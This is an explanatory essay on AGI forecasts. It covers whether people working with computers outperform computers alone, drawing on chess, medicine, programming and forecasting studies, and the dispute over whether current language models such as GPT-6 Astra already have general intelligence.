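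Hanson's 2150 is more than a century later than most of these, partly because he is predicting a bigger change. He expects economic growth to become "astronomical" when AGI arrives. A model could score above 95 on Khoja's test in 2028 without having that effect, for example if it were too unreliable to work alone or if robots still couldn't do most physical jobs. Khoja's and Hanson's predictions could then both be right.

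Experts' answers also vary with the question. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson notes that people give different timescales when asked, for instance, when most people will lose their jobs. He takes this as a reason to distrust AI researchers who say that human-level AI is 50 years away.

Older forecasts are another reason for caution. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that forecasters strongly tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. In four polls of experts in 2012 and 2013, the median date by which respondents gave AGI an even chance of arriving was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the poll.

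Opinions can also change within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how host Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, expectations were already moving the other way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. New models had given people good reason to reconsider, but if experts revise their estimates of the gap this quickly, they can't yet measure it well.

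## Whether people with computers stay ahead of computers alone

Forecasts of when machines will match people usually assume that the people work alone. But most people who think for a living use computers, and every new AI system is also a new tool for them. Some writers argue that a person working with a machine will therefore always do better than the machine alone.

### Computers as aids to thinking

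In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, mostly by looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on speech into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed leaving such work to computers. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations for which nobody had written a program. Licklider expected the partnership to think "much more effectively than man alone". He was willing to concede that machines alone would do better than the partnership in the distant future, but he expected a fairly long period before then in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual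 advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a broader plan to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. He imagined an architect at a large screen, with a computer "clerk" that draws the excavation for a new building and works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. He pointed out that someone from a culture without cars has the same basic abilities as a city driver but can't drive through traffic. For the same reason, he doubted that intelligence was the limit on how well a person could solve problems.

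Licklider claimed only a temporary lead for the partnership, but the computer scientist Fred Brooks set no time limit when he made a similar claim in a 1994 lecture. Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, summed it up as "IA > AI", where IA stands for intelligence amplification. He thought that, at any given level of technology, a mind and a machine can beat a machine that imitates a mind. If a computer ever beat the world chess champion, he wanted a rematch in which the champion had a good chess program to help, and he would bet on the champion. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov three years after the lecture (Mind Matters, 2018), but Kasparov had no computer to help him, so the match didn't test Brooks's bet.

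### Three claims about the lead

The idea that people with computers stay ahead can mean three things:

- The pair beats the machine. A person and today's machine together do better than today's machine alone.
- The lead lasts. This will still be true of every future machine.
- The lead grows. The pair will pull further ahead as machines improve.

The computer scientist Bishop makes the second claim in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He thinks a "humanity gap" separates the human mind from any digital computation, so a person working with a future AI will remain more powerful than that AI alone. He doesn't claim that the lead will grow. Brooks's formula also covers every level of technology, but he wrote only that a pair "can" win, which is true if some well-designed pair does. Licklider expected the lead to end.

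No one seems to clearly defend the third claim, that the lead of people with computers over computers alone will grow. The headline of Science Focus' *Augmented Intelligence* predicts that augmented intelligence "will be smarter than AI", but not that its lead will grow. Engelbart comes closest. He expected one improvement to set off a chain of others, and he wanted researchers to use their first gains in effectiveness to pursue the next ones. This is a reason to expect people with computers to keep improving. To show that their lead grows, he would also have needed to show that computers alone improve more slowly, which he didn't discuss.

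The lead of people with computers over computers alone can grow on some scales but not on others. If a machine gets 90 per cent of the answers right on a test, a human partner can add at most 10 percentage points. At 99 per cent, the partner can add at most 1, so the lead must eventually shrink as the machine improves. The lead can keep growing if it is measured by the value of the work. Suppose a person chooses the problems for a machine to work on, and good choices make its work 20 per cent more valuable. The person adds 20 when the machine's output is worth 100, and 200 when it is worth 1,000. The lead has grown tenfold, although the ratio between the pair's output and the machine's hasn't changed.

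### Bishop's three premises

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight.

The argument about consciousness is Bishop's own, and he calls it "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot becomes conscious by running a certain program. If we record everything its sensors detect for an hour, the program's run during that hour is a fixed sequence of states, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. We can match the successive states of a simple counter to the states in that sequence, and under this matching the counter has gone through the same run. A rock would do as well, because its physical state keeps changing. If going through the run is enough for consciousness, the counter and the rock are conscious too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program can make a machine conscious.

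The main reply, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that a computer running a program would have gone through a different sequence if its sensors had detected something else, whereas the rock would not. Bishop answers that things a program would have done, but didn't do, can't affect what it experienced. Philosophers still disagree about this, though Chalmers's condition does match what people ordinarily mean by running a program, which excludes rocks.

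For the second premise, Bishop relies on John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to put together replies in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols by rules, which is all a computer does, is not enough for understanding.

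The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person may understand a sentence that no single brain cell understands. Bishop defends Searle with the example of a joke. If someone tells a joke in Chinese, Searle may respond suitably but won't find it funny, whereas he will laugh at the same joke in English. This shows that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, which supporters of the systems reply already accept, but not that the system fails to understand it.

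The third premise comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof. Some computations never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Let A be a procedure that contains all the methods mathematicians know for showing that a computation never stops. A stops only when it has shown this. The argument then goes as follows:

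1. Number all the computations that take one number as their input.
2. Set A to examine each computation when its input is its own number. This task is itself a computation with one number as input, so it is on the list, say at number k.
3. Set A to examine computation k with the input k. A is now examining its own run. If it stopped, it would have shown that it never stops, which is a contradiction.
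4. So if A is sound, meaning that it never makes a mistake, it never stops. We have just worked this out, but A can't report it, because its only way of reporting is to stop.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians know something that A can't establish, so no such procedure can contain all of their understanding.

Critics reply that step 4 depends on the words "if A is sound". A computer can also prove that if A is sound, it never stops. To know more than the computer does, mathematicians would have to know that A never makes a mistake, and nobody knows this about a complete description of human mathematical reasoning. Bishop reports that none of the commentators in one debate disputed Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians don't use a procedure they can know to be sound. But mathematicians could still use a procedure that sometimes errs, or a sound one that they can't check, and a computer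 could do either. Bishop also quotes the philosopher John Burgess's observation that logicians disagree about exactly where the fallacy lies. This disagreement is a good reason to keep studying the argument, but it doesn't justify basing a forecast on it.

Even if computers lack consciousness and understanding, they don't necessarily perform worse than people. Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A Chinese speaker who joined Searle in the room would understand the conversation but wouldn't improve the answers. The argument about rocks and counters doesn't concern performance. Only Penrose's argument implies that people can do something machines can't, and it is the weakest of the three.

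Bishop wrote in 2021 that machines without genuine understanding would not be able to transfer knowledge from one domain to another. As evidence, he noted that the average conversation with the chatbot XiaoIce had stayed at about 23 turns for years, and he quoted a source close to the self-driving car company Waymo who had complained in 2018 of endless unusual cases. Neither example supports his case well any more, because language models can transfer some knowledge and hold long conversations, and Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. His arguments therefore don't establish that people with computers will stay ahead of computers alone, let alone that their lead will grow. Whether a person with a computer beats a computer alone today has to be tested by experiment.

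### When the pair wins

Suppose a machine answers 100 cases, getting 90 right and 10 wrong, and a person decides whether to accept each answer. If the person corrects half of the errors, the pair gains 5 right answers. But the person will also sometimes overrule the machine when it is right, and the pair beats the machine alone only if this happens in fewer than 5 of the 90 cases. With 2 such mistakes, the pair gets 93 right, and with 8 it gets 87.

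In general, the pair beats the machine if

c × (1 − a) > w × a,

where a is the share of cases in which the machine is right, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The table shows what happens as the machine improves, if the person still corrects half of the errors.

| Machine right, out of 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right answers the person can spoil before the lead is gone |
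| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 50 | 50 of 900, or 1 in 18 |
| 990 | 5 | 5 of 990, or 1 in 198 |
| 998 | 1 | 1 of 998 |

As the machine improves, the person has to be far more careful to stay useful. A better machine's remaining errors are probably also harder to notice, so the table likely overstates how many the person would catch. If the machine is right 990 times in 1,000 and the person corrects 10 per cent of its errors, spoiling more than one right answer makes the combined result worse than the machine's alone.

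A person working with a computer can always match its score by never overruling it, but then the person contributes nothing. To beat the computer alone, the person needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, for example because a patient has mentioned something that isn't in the file. Licklider assigned rare situations to people for much the same reason. Even if the person does improve accuracy, the gain may not be worth the time if the computer can handle hundreds of cases while the person checks one.

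### What happened in chess

In 2005, the website Playchess tested something like Brooks's bet with a "freestyle" tournament, which people could enter with any computers they liked. Kasparov described it in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Teams of people and computers beat even Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who finished ahead of several strong grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine. One tournament can't establish this, since luck also affects who wins, but it is good evidence that people could still improve on a chess engine's play in 2005.

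The lead of people with computers over computers alone later became less clear. In a freestyle event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly. Engines have become much stronger since. According to AI Impacts, the best engine in 2006 was rated about 50 points above the human record. With that gap, the best human player could expect to score about 43 out of 100 against the engine, counting a draw as half a point. By 2020 the gap had grown to 676 rating points, and the expected score had fallen to about 2 out of 100. Engines mostly play one another, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with people's, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

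A player that far behind is unlikely to choose a better move than the engine. People can still choose the engines and decide how long each one runs, but those decisions rarely change the result. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for a move, nearly every game is now a draw. There seems to be a limit to how well chess can be played, and as engines approach it, a person working with an engine has less room to do better than the engine alone.

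### Experiments with people and AI

Human-AI synergy means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. To test for it, researchers have to measure the person, the machine and the pair on the same tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 such experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone.

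Whether working together helped depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69, so people must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across all the experiments, pairs tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

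These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since most tested older systems that chose between a few options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, gave more promising results, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons. But if the pattern still holds, synergy should become rarer as machines overtake people at more tasks.

Trials in medicine have had similar results, with models that are already old. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only their usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on what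 it could do by itself.

Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. The arithmetic of corrected errors doesn't apply here, because it requires the machine to have all the facts and the person to see its answer. These users often left out important details or didn't pick up on the right suggestion.

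Many trials can't show synergy because they don't test the machine by itself. The Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) covered about 106,000 women who had breast screening. Radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than radiologists without it, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44 per cent. This is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

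METR's 2025 trial in programming has the same limit. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested that AI had begun to save time. METR didn't trust the estimate, partly because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It may soon be hard to find people willing to work without AI in such trials.

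Forecasting offers the best recent evidence of synergy. In a 2025 technical report, AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, compared its AI forecaster with the prices on prediction markets, which combine the judgements of many traders. The AI did worse than the markets, but a weighted combination of the two did better than the markets alone. Some of those traders may have used AI themselves, so the prices may not reflect human judgement alone.

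Combining a machine's forecasts with those of a less accurate person can improve on the machine alone, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose the machine's forecasts are typically off by 5 points and the person's by 10, and the errors are unrelated. A simple average is typically off by 5.6 points, which is worse than the machine alone. But if the machine's forecast counts for 80 per cent and the person's for 20, the typical error falls to 4.5. If the machine's own typical error falls to 1 point, the best weighting reduces it by only half a per cent. As long as people make different mistakes from the machine, people with computers can in principle keep a small lead over computers alone, but it shrinks as the machine gets better.

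### Equal tools for both sides

These results also affect what counts as a fair test of the gap between machines and people. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines equal tools. They also list tool use among the abilities an AGI should have, so a test that forbids tools leaves out part of what they want to measure. But psychologists usually restrict tools when they test people, because someone using a calculator isn't showing how well they do mental arithmetic.

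The rule of equal tools is easy to apply to a calculator or a search engine. In ARC-AGI-3, it would have meant giving the human testers a code interpreter when a machine had one. But if people may use any tool available to the machine, one of those tools could be a copy of the machine itself. They could then at least match its score by copying its answers, so no machine could surpass "human level".

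Suppose an unaided person scores 60 on a test. A machine from 2023 scores 70 and one from 2026 scores 90. A person who uses them well scores 75 with the first and 91 with the second.

| Year | Machine | Machine compared with an unaided person | Machine compared with a person using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 70 | 10 ahead | 5 behind |
| 2026 | 90 | 30 ahead | 1 behind |

By the second standard the machine is still below human level in 2026, although it has improved by 20 points. The machine also raised the standard itself by 16 points, without people learning anything. Readers who see only the last column might think that machines had progressed slowly.

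A tester can avoid this by limiting people to the tools in common use at a certain date. A 2021 cutoff, for example, could allow search engines and spreadsheets but not chatbots. This realistically represents a working adult without raising the standard with each new model. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and fewer people each year will be used to working that way, but a fixed standard is necessary to measure progress.

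The rising standard is still useful for a different question. A hospital that already has an AI system needs to know whether adding a doctor improves decisions enough to justify the cost, not whether the system beats a doctor who works without it. On this test, a person adds at most 1 point to the 2026 machine's score, as the last column shows. If that fell to zero, the hospital would have no reason to involve a doctor in those decisions for the sake of accuracy, though it might still want one to talk to the patient or take responsibility for mistakes.

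## The dispute over whether machines already have general intelligence

A hospital can decide whether to use an AI system without deciding whether the system has general intelligence. A yes or no answer to that larger question requires choosing a threshold and deciding what evidence would show that a machine has reached it. Better tests can often resolve disagreements about the evidence, but they can't show which threshold to choose.

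### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known threshold in 1950, to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine that both claim to be human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing expected them to ask about subjects such as mathematics, chess and poetry, so a machine would need broad abilities to pass.

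*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment whose main result became public in March 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was human.

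The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful context such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

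| Machine | With persona | Without persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

If interrogators were only guessing, a machine would score about 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that the people might have done as well if they had also been told to play a shy 19-year-old. In a later version with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent, Llama 56 and ELIZA 17.

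Few researchers took this as proof of general intelligence, partly because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could build the persona in through training. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but a test that depends so heavily on slang and shyness mostly measures something other than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

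The interrogators also rarely asked the kind of question Turing intended. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something that any AI should know, so a machine's knowledge could count against it. Others chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, a quality that looked much closer to intelligence in 1950 than it does now.

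### The argument that machines have passed

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that today's language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chen is a philosopher, Danks works on philosophy and data science, and Belkin and Bergen study AI and language. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.)

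Any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but people can recognise clear cases without one, according to the commentary summarised in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post with reader replies on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

The commentary starts from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, says AGI requires breadth and depth, so a system has to perform strongly in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, work like a brain or surpass people, because no individual person does all of that either.

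The four authors then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert level, which includes achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think leading models have reached expert level, and that nobody should demand superhuman level from a machine, since hardly any people reach it.

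The best part of the argument is that it holds machines to the same standard as people. We infer that other people understand things from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. If a stranger won an olympiad medal, discussed poetry and solved problems in physics and law, we would conclude that the stranger had general intelligence, even though this is much less evidence than we have for models.

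The commentary's answers to common objections vary in quality. Critics say that models lack bodies, and the commentary replies that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. Critics also say that models don't set their own goals. The commentary replies that the Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked.

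Daniel Story, a reader who replied on Daily Nous, points out that the authors define AGI by what humans can do but treat a demand for human motor skills as a bias towards humans. If the definition refers to human tasks, it is fair to ask about them. Another reader, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. He objects that the authors simply assume it doesn't in their example of the oracle.

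The answer about learning is weaker still. Critics say that models need far more data than children, and the commentary replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled, but Chollet's definition would call the faster learner more intelligent, so the reply rejects his definition without showing that it is wrong. It also ignores continued learning, which comes naturally to a chess master but not to a model whose weights are fixed after release.

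### Why behaviour may not be enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging a machine's intelligence by its answers. In principle, a large enough table could list a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might be larger than the visible universe, but its size doesn't matter to him because the example only has to show that intelligent answers can come from something unintelligent.

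He also explains why judging people and machines differently needn't be a bias. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real. If the shopper knows that many people make convincing fake fruit, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, answers that show intelligence in a person may not show it in a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike answers.

The table example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but not that language models work like the table. Models can solve private puzzles that their developers haven't seen, which is evidence against simple look-up. Maudlin's point about fake fruit is more useful. A person who solves a hard physics problem can almost certainly remember it the next day, so a physics exam is also indirect evidence of a person's memory. It isn't evidence of a language model's memory, so a tester has to check that separately.

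*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply from the same month, objects that the Nature commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because a system might be general without being as good as people. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes an earlier case for the weaker claim, that language models are general, by comparing them with ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, so it was already a general-purpose computer. By that standard, language models have been general for years. This doesn't show that they match people, which most definitions of "AGI" require.

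### What critics think is missing

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, wants a machine to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected such a machine in two or three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April of that year he thought machines still needed to learn continually from new experience, remember better, reason more reliably and perform more consistently. Most adults can do these things to a useful degree, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a machine that is supposed to match people.

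Hassabis has also proposed a much harder test. According to Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Models already trained on later physics cannot take this test fairly. Nearly every physicist would fail it. The test makes sense if AGI means being able to do anything a human mind has ever done, but not if it means matching a typical person.

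Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares four leading definitions of AGI and concludes that AI doesn't meet them yet. He thinks models are still worse than almost everyone at managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thinks they are bad at dealing with people who try to cheat them and at judging how confident to be. He wrote this when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, so later systems may have closed some of these gaps.

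Some people reply that the model is intelligent enough and only needs better software around it. Todd answers that building this software is a large part of the problem, and that until someone has done it, the AGI doesn't exist. This is a fair standard for a finished system, but it doesn't settle whether the missing part is intelligence or engineering.

Gary Marcus told Axios in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that language models are useful but will probably never bring about the revolution their developers promised. Melanie Mitchell says in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that models which excel at advanced mathematics still sometimes fail at primary-school problems or change their answer when someone rewords the question. She says these unhumanlike failures have persisted as models have improved.

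### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute became much more public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

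OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI. Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman describes AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had a practical role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said that no contract still depended on it.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy as well as ability. Astra could fill in forms, update records and build websites largely by itself. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating processes with several steps. These figures show progress towards autonomy, but they don't come close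 to showing that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus called this "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that Marcus thought Astra still fell short of conventional definitions, because strong results in areas such as programming don't show that a system is capable in general. But gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* also quotes him calling the model "pretty impressive" and noting reports that it was a genuine advance.

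The strongest evidence that Astra is AGI was its performance on ARC-AGI-3, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that even the test's designers don't treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof is correct, it is the kind of discovery that the Nature commentary reserves for its superhuman level. But a person took part, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

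It also suggests that machines may not pass the three levels in order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" AI, one with an extremely jagged profile. Such a system could make a historic discovery in mathematics before it could reliably learn an office job.

### The choices that decide the verdict

The two sides compare machines with different groups of people. A model that can win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad is better at mathematics than almost anyone chosen at random. Todd thinks this is the wrong comparison because employers hire specialists rather than random people. The Nature paper replies, in effect, that a person can be intelligent without being a specialist in everything, so a machine can be too.

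They also disagree about whose abilities the machine has to match. Suppose there are 100 professions, each person is qualified in one, and a machine is as good as the average professional in 40. It has a far wider range than any individual, but can't replace the professionals in the other 60. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive that humans do. The machine in this example meets that definition only if "humans" means one person at a time rather than everyone together.

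Another question is whether one severe weakness disqualifies a machine. David Duffy, replying on Daily Nous, compares models with people whose neurological conditions prevent them from forming new memories. He doesn't think such conditions take away a person's general intelligence. But someone who can't remember yesterday's instructions would struggle in most jobs, so the comparison is better support for calling a model intelligent than for saying it can do what people do.

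The sides disagree about reliability in a similar way. The *Nature* article says that models make things up but people also have false memories. Another reader objects that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. An employer can work around known weaknesses by checking the doubtful answers, but if nobody knows which answers are doubtful, someone has to check them all. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes the later GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in several ways. Someone who considers reliability part of intelligence would find that description almost contradictory.

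The table applies several thresholds to the same kinds of system. People on both sides can accept every fact in the middle column.

| Threshold | Relevant fact | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeming human in a short typed conversation | Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people | Passed |
| Strong performance in many cognitive areas, without having to master them all | Models do expert work in mathematics, science and language | Passed, according to the Nature authors |
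| Having all the main cognitive abilities of a person | Models don't retain new skills by themselves | Not passed |
| Outperforming people at most paid work | No test covers most paid work, and robots do badly at physical jobs | Not shown |

### Whether critics keep moving the threshold

Researchers have complained for decades that people stop calling something intelligent once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, known as the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*. A popular version of the complaint is that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. Chess, reading printed text and recognising speech all seemed to require intelligence until computers did them, and then many people called them mere computation.

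Belkin thinks some people resist the idea of machine intelligence because it threatens their belief that humans are special, as Copernicus and Darwin did. That may well explain some of the resistance, but Todd has a different motive for rejecting the claim that today's systems are AGI. He worries that people who believe it will conclude that AGI changes little and won't prepare for something much more powerful. Neither motive is evidence about whether machines already have general intelligence.

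Critics can reply that the old tests were poor proxies for what their designers cared about. The clearest example is chess. Deep Blue won without most human mental abilities, which removed the reason for using chess as a test of general intelligence, so dropping it was a correction. Researchers also have good reason to doubt that passing the Turing test shows general intelligence when a change of persona makes the difference between failing and passing.

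A critic who changes a test should be able to name the ability the test was meant to detect and show that a machine can pass without that ability. If the critic's only reason for a new test is that a machine passed the old one, it is fair to complain that the critic is moving the threshold.

Forrester makes that complaint about Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* in 2025 but later referred to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. If Forrester is right, those requirements are too strict for a machine that only has to match people. But Marcus can reject the claim about Astra without relying on the bet. A model without lasting memory can't meet the 2025 definition, and Astra's supporters have no published score showing that Astra meets it.

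Supporters of the claim have also moved the threshold, usually downwards. Before Astra's release, Huang told an interviewer that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia. People built Nvidia, so by his account those agents still couldn't do something people had done.
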